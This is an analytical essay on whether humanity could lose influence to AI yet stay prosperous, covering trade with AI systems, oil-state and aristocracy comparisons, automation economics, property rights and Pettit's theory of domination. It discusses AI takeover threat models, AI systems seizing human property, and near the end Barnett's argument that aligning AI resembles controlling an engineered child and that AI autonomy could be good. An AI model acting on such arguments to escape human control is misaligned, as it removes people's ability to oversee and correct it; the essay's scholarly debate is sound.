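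The two versions of the objection conflict over property. Barnett and colleagues' version works only if people's legal claims to shares, land and pensions survive an unprecedented economic change. Thompson expects abundance to change how people think about property rights, and finds it odd to imagine highly capable machines still obeying the property law of 2025. He calls a future in which people cannot control AI "more realistic" than the one Trammell and Patel describe. His reassurance about welfare therefore holds only if AI stays under control, which he doesn't assume.

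Losing paid work need not make people poor if they can live well on property and transfers. According to this objection, people may lose economic relevance, but this does not lead to a loss of welfare.

### Trade with AI systems

Trammell and Patel assume that people own the machines. Barnett has also argued that people could do well alongside AI systems that own property and pursue goals of their own. He made the case in January 2025, in the comments under the forum post that announced Kulveit and colleagues' paper. The world is not zero-sum, he wrote, and there is "ample opportunity for peaceful and mutually beneficial trade" with AI systems that want different things from us. (He also thinks the AI systems' own interests may count morally, which is a separate argument.)

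Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to sell once machines could do nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retirees do now. Turner then asked whether people would earn as high a return on their capital as AI systems would on theirs. If not, the AI systems might eventually own all the capital.

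Barnett had explained the previous year why AI systems would trade even when they could take what they wanted. He did so in an exchange under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Like Bales, he pointed to the costs and risks of force, and he argued that these usually make a settlement better than conflict, whether or not the two sides share values. Economists' simple models already treat people as indifferent to strangers but do not predict constant war. Dung replied that a single, well-coordinated agent with enough power and no concern for people would plausibly still try to take control. He found the outcome harder to predict if AI systems were divided or cared about people a little.

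Suppose people and AI systems are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Both sides believe that the AI systems would win everything with 99% probability. The AI systems then expect 99 − 10 = 89 from fighting, and people expect 1 − 10 = −9. Any peaceful division that gives the AI systems at least 89 is better for both sides than a war. The model therefore predicts peace, but people would get at most 11, and even a settlement that gave them almost nothing would be better for them than fighting.

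It also does not always predict peace. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that the two sides might disagree about their chances. If people thought they had a 50% chance of winning, they would refuse anything below 50 − 10 = 40. The AI systems would still demand 89. The demands add up to 129, so no division of 100 could satisfy both. Wei Dai had the impression that economists are still confused about what causes wars, and that their models do not justify much confidence here.

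If Barnett is right about trade, people can keep what they need without sharing goals with AI systems or being stronger than them. That would undermine Hendrycks's inference that AI systems will displace people if they outcompete them. It would also remove one motive for the violent takeover in Part II of Christiano's post. But the objection mainly addresses losses of welfare, since people trading from such a weak position may live comfortably while deciding very little.

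### A small share of a large total

In the same 2024 exchange, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, people live in permanent poverty and oppression. He considered the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and the second much worse and less likely. He argued that a writer who does not separate them can show that something in this broad range is likely and then imply that it is bad. Dung agreed that he could have been clearer and said he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

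People with 1% of the world's income could be richer or poorer than before, depending on how much the total has grown. Suppose people now receive all of a world income of 100. As a group, they gain in absolute terms if their new share multiplied by the growth factor of the economy is greater than 1. If income grows a thousandfold and their share falls to 1%, they have 1,000, ten times what they had. If income grows only fiftyfold and their share is still 1%, they have 50, half what they had. The tenfold growth that Barnett and colleagues call very conservative would leave people better off only if they kept more than 10% of the total.

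Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a forecast in which AI freezes the distribution of wealth, so those who start with little stay far behind the rich forever. The post suggests that such a world might be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity would "let even the poor live like kings". The original forecast, which the post quotes, compares the best case to a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone has a great standard of living. Despite their high welfare, the poor in this future would have almost no influence. The forecast warns that people without much capital would no longer "have a chance of affecting the broader world".

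Barnett thinks people could be safe with little power because nearly everyone is in that position already. In a comment on the post about gradual disempowerment, he wrote, "Compared to the collective power of all other humans combined, you are extremely weak." The rest of the world could easily kill an ordinary person or take her possessions. Yet she does not live in constant fear, because courts and police protect her without her having to become powerful. He argued that laws could protect people from much more powerful AI systems in the same way.

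Turner doubted that such laws would bind AI systems far more intelligent than people, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison depends on who would enforce the law and why. An ordinary person today lives among millions of others who need the same courts.

The claim that people with a small share will eventually lose what they have predicts an absolute loss of welfare, and durable legal protection would prove it wrong. Such protection would leave open whether having little influence is bad in itself. Barnett also denies that it is, but figures for income or growth could not show that he is right.

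### Sceptics who expect people to keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. They expect people to keep control of AI, so they do not argue that people would be comfortable after losing it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe the feared process as a chain in which more capable AI systems gain more power and people then lose control of them. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that capable systems need not gain dangerous amounts of power, since companies, regulators and states decide what the systems may do.

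They also think people have many options between checking every decision and trusting a machine completely. They agree that a person who had to approve each action would end up as a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor, which is the pressure Hendrycks described in his example of an advertising company. But auditors can test a system before its release, monitoring can alert someone when it behaves unusually, and a circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it passes a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what it needs for its task, so a program that schedules deliveries could not also move the company's money.

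On competitive pressure, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI usually makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulation can deal with the exceptions. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently. People know which company to blame when a car crashes, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected society, so social media companies had less reason to be careful.

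If they are right, structural arguments that predict a general loss of control over AI are wrong, whatever happens to living standards. They also expect humans to remain economically relevant, with a growing share of jobs consisting of supervising AI systems and specifying what those systems should do. This would remove both the cause in Kulveit and colleagues' argument and the outcome in Hendrycks's. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

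That confidence depends partly on predictions that can fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It says control is much easier if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and especially if worries about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. The essay also excludes military AI from its analysis, so it does not address Christiano's scenario of an army that ignores its commanders.

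They also accept that people could lose some influence. They expect that AI could worsen inequality, concentrate power, weaken the free press and help authoritarian governments. They consider these dangers extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential", and attribute them to people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Their account would therefore cover a government whose officials kept control of their AI systems and used them to ignore citizens, who would lose influence over the officials as a result.

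## Can people stay well off when their work is not needed?

The optimists' historical evidence comes from two centuries in which people grew richer and economies needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue, roughly, that people became better off because of that need, or because of the influence it gave them. If so, the trend could reverse once machines do the work. Barnett's view is roughly that prosperity came from productive machines and secure property, in which case it could continue.

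No whole population has ever lived through a time when nobody needed its work, so both sides rely on partial comparisons. The two most useful are countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil and aristocrats who lived on rent.

### Governments that live on oil

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing wages. Drago and Laine expect something similar of a government funded by AI companies. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil-funded governments are less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of national income. His model predicts a state's score from its oil, other minerals and income per head five years earlier, while controlling for its previous score, the Muslim share of its population and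 its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Oil alone lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points in a state that relied on it as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995. Doubling income raised the score by about 0.6 points in the model. Growing richer therefore generally went with more democracy, but much less so when the money came from oil. Ross also calculated the net effect of a new oilfield worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. The score fell by 0.93 points if income per head had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

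Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. Farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports, and most of the money goes to private producers before any reaches the state. This fits the idea that governments listen to people they depend on. So does Ross's finding that states were more democratic when they raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and goods. However, adding these taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the effect of the taxes faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which may have helped their rulers resist demands for democracy.

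The main weakness of this design is that the countries it compares differ in many ways besides oil. When Ross allowed for whatever was distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. A stricter method, fixed effects, removes every lasting difference between countries and looks only at changes within each one. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil was no longer significant when he used this method.

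Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their argument on this problem. Using data going back to 1800 and fixed effects, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, more resource wealth went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

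Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data, that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments took over the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

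Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past, because this makes oil look harmless. These states became somewhat more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but they fell behind countries without oil, which were democratising much faster.

This reply is convincing for the period since about 1980, and it holds up under fixed effects. The estimated effect is modest, though, and depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. A large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score over the next five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Among the countries that produced oil after 1984, oil explained roughly 3% of the variation in their scores. So a government that does not need its people's taxes is somewhat less likely to give them a say, but other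 factors matter far more.

### High incomes with and without a vote

These studies measure influence, but comparing Norway with the Gulf monarchies helps show what happens to welfare. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth 13% of national income in Norway, 34% in Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians and citizens of the richest Gulf states all have high incomes. Norwegians regularly vote their governments out, while ruling families hold most of the power in those Gulf states.

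Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Ross saw no sign that large oil discoveries had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and Andersen and Ross cite later studies in which oil helps authoritarian governments survive but has no average effect on democracies. This is encouraging for people who already have a vote when AI revenue arrives. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay tax on their wages, so Norway's experience doesn't show how it would treat citizens whose work had no value.

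The Gulf monarchies are better evidence that people can live well with little influence, at least for several decades. This is why Barnett and colleagues use Qatar's citizens as a precedent. But Qatar withholds most state benefits from the migrants who do nearly all the work. They cannot vote, and their right to stay generally depends on having an employer.

Qatar needs the migrants' work far more than the citizens', yet it treats the citizens much better. This is a problem for Duvenaud's view that states treat people well because they need them. But it is not very reassuring about automation, because the citizens' comfort depends on who the rulers think belongs. All of humanity would be in the citizens' position only if whoever controlled the machines' output thought everyone belonged.

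People in poor countries have the most reason to doubt that people can stay well off when their work is not needed. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive once they had modern equipment. If machines can do all the work, that advantage disappears, and each country's relative income depends mainly on how much capital it starts with. A builder from Nepal can now work in Qatar and send home part of his wages, but after full automation Qatar would have no reason to let him in.

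### What happened to the aristocracy

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners in Europe lived on rent and dominated politics. Barnett argues that these aristocrats' personal interests did not depend on their class staying in charge. Many profited from industry, and some became industrialists. In his view, people today could likewise benefit from AI as individuals, even while humanity's share of wealth and influence shrinks.

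In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit cites Beren Millidge, who draws a different lesson from the same history. Millidge argues that owning capital will not keep people in power. When industrialisation began, the aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled the state, which should have been ideal, yet it lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

Millidge offers several reasons. The most valuable capital shifted from farmland to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms that existing investors did not own. A landlord could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus because he knew what a field would yield. He did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain and reinvested it. Owners also knew less about a business than its managers did, and this gap would widen if the managers were AI systems.

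These losses compound. If the original owners' share of wealth shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, it halves in 69 rounds. If it shrinks by half in each round, about 3% of it is left after five. Faster growth shortens each round.

Barnett and Millidge describe different losses, and both can be right. Suppose an earl in 1780 controls two seats in Parliament and loses three children to infections. His descendant today is a dentist with a pleasant house, two healthy children and one vote. The family has lost nearly all its influence but is better off in most other ways. Millidge accepts this. He thinks aristocrats' descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industrialisation, and he expects people to live considerably better during the transition to AI even as their economic power declines.

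The earl's family was lucky to be British. French and Russian revolutionaries took aristocrats' land and killed some of them, so people who lost influence did sometimes lose everything else. The dentist also works for a living. When rents stopped supporting aristocratic families, their children could become lawyers, officers or managers, because the new economy needed educated people. After full automation, people who ran out of capital could not fall back on a job.

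Millidge's forecast also has a weak point. Wealth shifted away from the landowners because industrialists were working for themselves. If AI systems ran businesses entirely on their owners' behalf, people could keep the gains from new industries even if they understood little about them. Keeping their wealth therefore depends on keeping control of the AI systems, and Millidge advises preventing these systems from pursuing long-term aims independently of people.

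### When machines replace the last workers

The effect of automation on wages can change direction suddenly. Suppose each chair needs an hour of cutting and an hour of assembly. Elena makes four chairs in an eight-hour day, sells them for 50 each and earns 200 (ignoring the cost of wood). Then a machine takes over the cutting for 5 a chair. Elena can now assemble eight chairs a day, and if the price stays the same she earns 8 × 45 = 360. Automation has nearly doubled her pay because she is still needed for the assembly.

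A second machine then learns to assemble chairs, also for 5 each. Now nobody will pay Elena more than 5 a chair, so she earns 40 a day. Someone who had studied only the first machine would have predicted that the second would make her richer.

Machines can now make a chair for 10. If the price falls to that level, Elena's 40 still buys four chairs, as many as before any of the machines arrived. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell makes a similar point about whole economies. People will still be able to do as much as they ever could, and they can gain by trading with machines that are better at some tasks than others, so wages might rise even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. But Elena can buy only a fifth as much of anything that has kept its old price. If that includes land, cheaper chairs will do little to help her pay rent. Trammell also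 thinks wages could fall to zero.

People might stay economically relevant by selling things that only a person can provide, such as live music. Once everyone has more machine-made goods than they can use, they might spend most of their income on concerts. Trammell takes this seriously but doubts that it will keep labour's share of income high. Land and unspoilt beaches will also stay scarce, so people may spend their money on those instead, and people and companies may go on spending to outdo one another in lawsuits or advertising. A concert also takes an evening, and machines may offer better ways to spend it. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector are now less than 0.6% of national income.

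Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of national income could fall a long way without approaching zero. It would reach zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people in all work. Otherwise, it would approach zero only if capital kept growing without limit, and people would keep investing only if returns always covered their machines' loss of value and rewarded them for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. In Albrecht's middle scenario, capital's share settles at perhaps 50% to 70%. People would still earn a good part of national income by working, and governments would still have wages to tax.

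If wages become negligible, people will need to own assets or be supported by someone who does. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which is of little use in building or running robots. So even if people owned every machine on Earth, many would have almost nothing to live on without redistribution.

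Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But capital can move abroad. They imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all his new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital after around a decade if he earns 5% a year, or after a year if he earns 100%. They therefore expect effective capital taxes to require international cooperation, which they are not very hopeful about. Albrecht argues that taxing capital would also lower wages while people still work, because it would reduce investment.

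Redistribution also depends on ordinary people keeping their political influence after their work is no longer needed. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep it through their ability to cause damage, since AI may make dangerous weapons easier to build. They compare this to going to the gym once a job no longer keeps you fit. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to keep the human population small and closely guarded. His reply seems right, and it leaves Trammell and Patel without a convincing account of why democracy would last.

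### A shrinking share and the price of land

Suppose people's wealth grows by 4% a year, while total wealth, including whatever AI systems own, grows by 20%. After 20 years, people have 1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.19 times as much as at the start. Total wealth is 1.20²⁰ ≈ 38.3 times as large, so people's share of the total is 2.19 / 38.3 ≈ 5.7% of what it was.

| Years | People's wealth | Total wealth | People's share, compared with the start |
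|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 24% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 38.3 | 5.7% |
| 40 | 4.8 | 1,470 | 0.3% |

After 20 years, people can buy 2.2 times as many cars or chairs if the prices of manufactured goods have not changed. They can buy only 5.7% as much land if its price has risen in line with total wealth. Land prices would rise at roughly that rate if landowners kept receiving the same share of all income. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at around 5% and think it may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Land prices would then rise even faster.

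For a long time, the loss would be only relative. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, at about $920 an acre. Someone with that much wealth could buy 447 acres today. In this example, she could buy 26 acres after 20 years and 1.5 acres after 40. Suppose it takes one acre to house and feed her, and that no invention reduces this. Her wealth would no longer buy what she needs after

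*n* = ln(447) / ln(1.20/1.04) ≈ 43 years.

By then she would have more than five times the money she started with, and her wealth would not have fallen in any year. Even so, her relative loss would have become an absolute one.

She would avoid this if she had bought the acre at the beginning and kept it. People currently own nearly all the private land on Earth, and if land prices rose by 20% a year, those who kept their land would quickly grow wealthier too. Humanity as a whole could end up in her position only if people sold most of their land or lost it through taxes, debt or force. Renters would be in trouble much sooner than owners.

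It also matters why people's wealth grows by only 4% a year. A family with $411,000 in savings might earn 20% and spend most of the return, which would give it about $66,000 to spend in the first year and slightly more each year after. Another family might be able to earn only 4% and have to reinvest all of it to grow at the same rate, leaving it nothing to live on. Both families' shares of total wealth would fall equally fast. A falling share is therefore weak evidence about welfare unless we also know what people can spend and which scarce things they already own.

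### Whether property rights would survive

The woman who owns an acre is safe only if she keeps it. Barnett expects the law to protect people from stronger AI systems, much as it now protects them from stronger people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says Trammell and Patel's essay assumes such protection without stating it, one of several unstated assumptions he doubts. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that property rights have not historically withstood changes of this size.

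Mowshowitz argues that people would have a problem whether or not AI systems could own property. If AI systems could not own property, they would find it very difficult to do business. If they could, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital. The AI systems might then agree to take what people still owned while respecting one another's claims. He says such seizures have commonly happened to groups that held a large part of a society's wealth but had little power.

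Some people, including Guive Assadi, want to give AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. An AI system that owned a great deal would benefit from courts that protected its property. It would also have a reason to protect human property if taking it would make every other owner feel less secure. That effect is plausible where the law treats all owners alike, but much less so where everyone can see which owners are human.

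The oil industry is an example of selective confiscation. Andersen and Ross report that almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. The companies had contracts, and several of the world's most powerful governments had an interest in defending them. Most of these countries kept private property but took it from owners who were easy to identify and whom they needed less than before.

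Governments can also weaken owners without confiscating anything. Trammell and Patel mention the fee tail, a legal arrangement that stopped heirs from selling the family estate. Most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago, which made it easier for an extravagant heir to lose everything. But some British aristocratic families still own large estates generations after they stopped running the country. They kept their land under governments elected mainly by people who had none, which is good evidence that property can outlast political dominance. However, those families could still vote, and judges and ministers often came from the same schools and social circles.

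Even Mowshowitz accepts that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable in a world this rich. Writers disagree about whether anyone would keep collecting it for people who could do nothing in return.

Oil states could provide some evidence if their revenues fell for a long time. Their rulers would have to choose whose benefits to cut, and researchers could compare the cuts with those in democracies that had lost a similar amount of revenue. If citizens without a vote did about as well as citizens of the democracies, welfare would seem to depend less on influence than Kulveit and colleagues believe. If they did much worse, the optimists would have to explain how people will keep their influence.

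Automation itself could provide a better test, since some countries will probably automate faster than others. If people who had lost their jobs kept their incomes only where they could still vote governments out, their lasting prosperity would depend on their influence. Barnett's case would be much stronger if they kept their incomes even where they had no vote. In both situations, human officials would still be enforcing the law. To learn whether property would be safe once they no longer did, we would need to know whether courts that relied on AI systems still ruled against rich AI-run companies, and whether the companies paid.

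## Does losing influence matter if people stay well off?

Suppose courts keep protecting human property, dividends and transfers keep arriving, and everyone lives comfortably for good. This would remove the fear of poverty, but anyone who still considers the outcome bad has to explain why. The usual explanations are that humanity has lost its potential, that people are no longer free, or that they cannot protect themselves if things get worse.

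### Humanity's long-term potential

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Kulveit and colleagues use similar language about people who lose influence but not comfort. If "potential" means the good lives that people could have had, a comfortable population has lost potential only if people would otherwise have lived even better or been much more numerous. "Potential" could also mean the power to choose between futures, which a population without influence has lost however well it lives. Influence is valuable apart from welfare only under this second meaning.

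Ord's explanation, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, contains elements of both. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, so without them there might be nobody left to work out what is best and try to bring it about. He also says that humanity's potential is what it can achieve through everyone's combined actions. People who are kept comfortable by machines achieve very little in this sense. But Ord seems to value the capacity largely for its results, and in the post's interpretation, his definition is about humanity's potential "to cause morally valuable outcomes". On that reading, people need influence to have potential, but the influence matters because of the good they could do with it.

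Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, concludes that humanity's "potential" is best understood as expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, rather than as the value of the best future still possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that its subjects have about a 1% chance of overthrowing, and she thinks the takeover should count as a catastrophe. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a lasting dictatorship is worth 2. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so by that measure humanity has lost nothing. But the expected value after the takeover is only 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

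She also considers defining potential as the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can, which is closer to the power to choose. She objects that this rules out dictatorships by assumption, since a humanity that acted well would not keep one. The objection is weaker when AI systems are in charge, because people might then behave perfectly and still change almost nothing. A humanity without influence would have little potential in this sense, even if it was comfortable.

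Plain expected value can give the opposite answer. Suppose people who governed themselves would fight wars and neglect the poor, averaging 60 on some scale of welfare, while AI caretakers would give everyone 90. If only welfare has value, handing power to the caretakers increases humanity's potential. Many people would find that hard to accept. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe, so someone could count self-government as such a value. But they would need a separate argument that self-government has value apart from welfare, because the word "potential" doesn't provide one.

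### Freedom and the well-treated dependant

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers such a defence in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). He says that one agent interferes with another by removing an option, making it more burdensome, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. One agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. She can say what she likes only because he permits it. Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where having an indulgent master did not change a slave's status.

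Another of his cases is Nora, in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Prospect's *Just freedom: Philip Pettit and the republican idea of liberty* explains that her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. If Torvald doubled her allowance, Nora would be richer but no freer, because he could still take it away.

People who lived on payments from a government they could not influence would be in much the same position. Pettit told Prospect that a benevolent despot could conceivably ensure that citizens treated one another justly, but he thinks the citizens would be free only if they shared control of the government equally. On this view, influence over the state is part of freedom and is worth having even if it makes no one richer or safer. Losing it would therefore matter even if people stayed prosperous permanently.

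Pettit requires adequate protection, not perfect protection, for basic liberties such as speaking, moving home and making contracts. He does not require people to influence everything. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Someone with a negligible share of the world's wealth could pass it. So could the people in Bales's example who keep the Earth but not the galaxy, provided they govern themselves and the AI systems cannot interfere with them at will. Pettit's argument therefore supports the worry about unaccountable governments much better than the worry that humanity will no longer steer civilisation as a whole.

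Pettit also holds that only agents can dominate, including companies, states and other groups that act together. An AI system might qualify, since he counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. A market does not qualify, which makes his argument hard to apply to structural arguments, in which people often lose influence to a process that nobody directs.

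Some philosophers think that systems can dominate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the labour republicans, who argued that workers without land or tools had to find a master, and so were unfree even before anyone hired them. It also mentions warehouses where an algorithm sets the workload and cuts the hours of slow workers, who typically cannot contest its decisions. Pettit's side replies that such systems help agents to dominate but do not dominate anyone themselves. On that view, people who lost influence over what the economy produced would be unfree only if some company, government or AI system gained power over them as a result.

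The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint in cases like these is about inferiority. As Pettit presents the view, it is bad for one person to rank beneath another, and only human beings can be superiors in this sense. Kolodny and Pettit could both object if a few people owned the machines and ruled everyone else, but only Pettit could object if AI systems ruled and no human being was in charge. Pettit replies that people in servitude object mainly to the power others have over them, and only secondarily to their low rank. He adds that, on Kolodny's view, Torvald could solve Nora's problem just by being entirely well-meaning, with no change in the law. This seems a good reason to prefer Pettit's account.

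### Influence as insurance

People without influence might be comfortable but unable to do anything about a later decline. Suppose everyone's welfare starts at 100, and in each decade there is a 10% chance that whoever is in charge adopts a policy that halves it. People with influence get the policy reversed by the end of the decade, while people without influence can never get it reversed. The table shows expected welfare for both groups, and for a third group that has no influence but whose rulers are careful enough to reduce the chance of a bad policy to 1% per decade.

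| Decade | With influence | Without influence | Without influence, careful rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 80 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 95 | 67 | 95.2 |
| 20 | 95 | 56 | 90.9 |

If the rulers are no more careful than the people would be, influence makes no difference in the first decade, but by the tenth, people who have it are about 28 points better off. If the rulers are more careful, people without influence do better for the first century because they suffer fewer mistakes. After that they do worse, because nobody corrects the mistakes that do occur.

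The insurance argument is about expected welfare. If there were no chance of a bad policy, everyone would stay at 100 and the insurance would be worth nothing. Someone who values influence only as insurance therefore agrees with the living-standards objection that welfare is what matters, but disagrees about the risk to it. Duvenaud's warning that people without power would be very vulnerable is a worry of this kind, so a convincing argument that prosperity would last would answer it.

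Pettit argues that a person in someone else's power has a complaint about the power itself, however unlikely the other person is to use it. He distinguishes this complaint from the worry that the other person will interfere, which grows or shrinks with the probability of interference.

### Everyday dependence

One reply is that people accept dependence all the time. A patient under anaesthetic cannot supervise the surgeon, and airline passengers cannot fly the plane. If dependence were bad in itself, much of modern life would be unacceptable.

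Philosophers call a similar problem "cheap domination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor whose students could force him out of the room if they all tried. If this counts as domination, everyone is always subject to it and there is little point in complaining. Pettit and his allies answer that a group able to dominate the professor could form but does not yet exist, because the students have not organised themselves and have no reason to expect one another to join in.

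This answer partly supports Barnett's comparison with an ordinary person today, since the billions of people who could overpower her are not organised against her. But this doesn't show that she would be free among AI systems that already acted together and that no human court could restrain.

Passengers can also choose another airline, and voters can change the rules that airlines have to follow. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of the infrastructure, but they need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. Pointing to surgeons and pilots answers people who object to relying on machines as such, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who predict that people will lose much of this ability.

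### If only welfare counts

A welfarist judges outcomes only by how well lives go. If everyone's life goes equally well in two worlds, a welfarist has to call the worlds equally good, even if people govern themselves in only one of them. So if prosperity is secure, a welfarist can object to people losing influence only on the grounds that they might have lived even better if they had kept it.

If welfarism is true, then, the insurance argument fails whenever prosperity is certain, and the argument from potential fails if potential means welfare and people could not have been better off. Pettit thinks that freedom matters as well as welfare, so appealing to welfarism against him only restates the disagreement.

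The reply also depends on what welfare is. Some welfarists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, wants a say in how her town is run. On this view, losing that say makes her life worse in that respect, even if her pension doubles. If welfare is only pleasant experience, she loses nothing unless the loss bothers her.

### If AI systems' lives count too

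Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, makes a bolder claim, which is that losing influence to AI systems could be good on balance. He limits this to peaceful disempowerment, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls a long way, but AI systems do not attack people, impoverish them or take away all their rights. His argument goes roughly as follows:

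1. Whether a mind deserves freedom depends on what kind of mind it is. It makes no difference whether the mind is biological.
2. Advanced AI systems will probably have complex preferences of their own, and perhaps conscious experiences.
3. People let children grow up, pursue their own goals and become powerful. They should eventually let AI systems with suitable minds do the same.

Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who had a child genetically engineered to serve them, and who rewrote any wishes the child developed for itself. He thinks most people would be horrified, and that researchers who try to align AI systems with human preferences are doing something uncomfortably similar. But he accepts that people should be cautious about giving AI systems the freedom to develop their own wishes, because they know much less about how AI systems will behave than about how children will.

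Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, defend a more general version of the first step, that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. The second step is much less certain. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out AI systems having the full range of human mental capacities, including consciousness, in the long run. This is a reason to take Barnett's argument seriously, but it is weaker than Barnett's claim that AI systems will probably have such minds.

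The AI systems would also have to live well. In a comment on Barnett's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that people could make so many copies of AI workers that the workers' wages would fall to subsistence level. He noted that commoners gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, and AI systems might be unable to do that.

If AI systems did flourish, Barnett's argument would badly damage the argument from potential. Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agent that people create. Greaves similarly thinks it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient kind of being replaces humans as the dominant one on Earth. Neither view gives much reason to regret good and happy AI systems steering civilisation instead of people.

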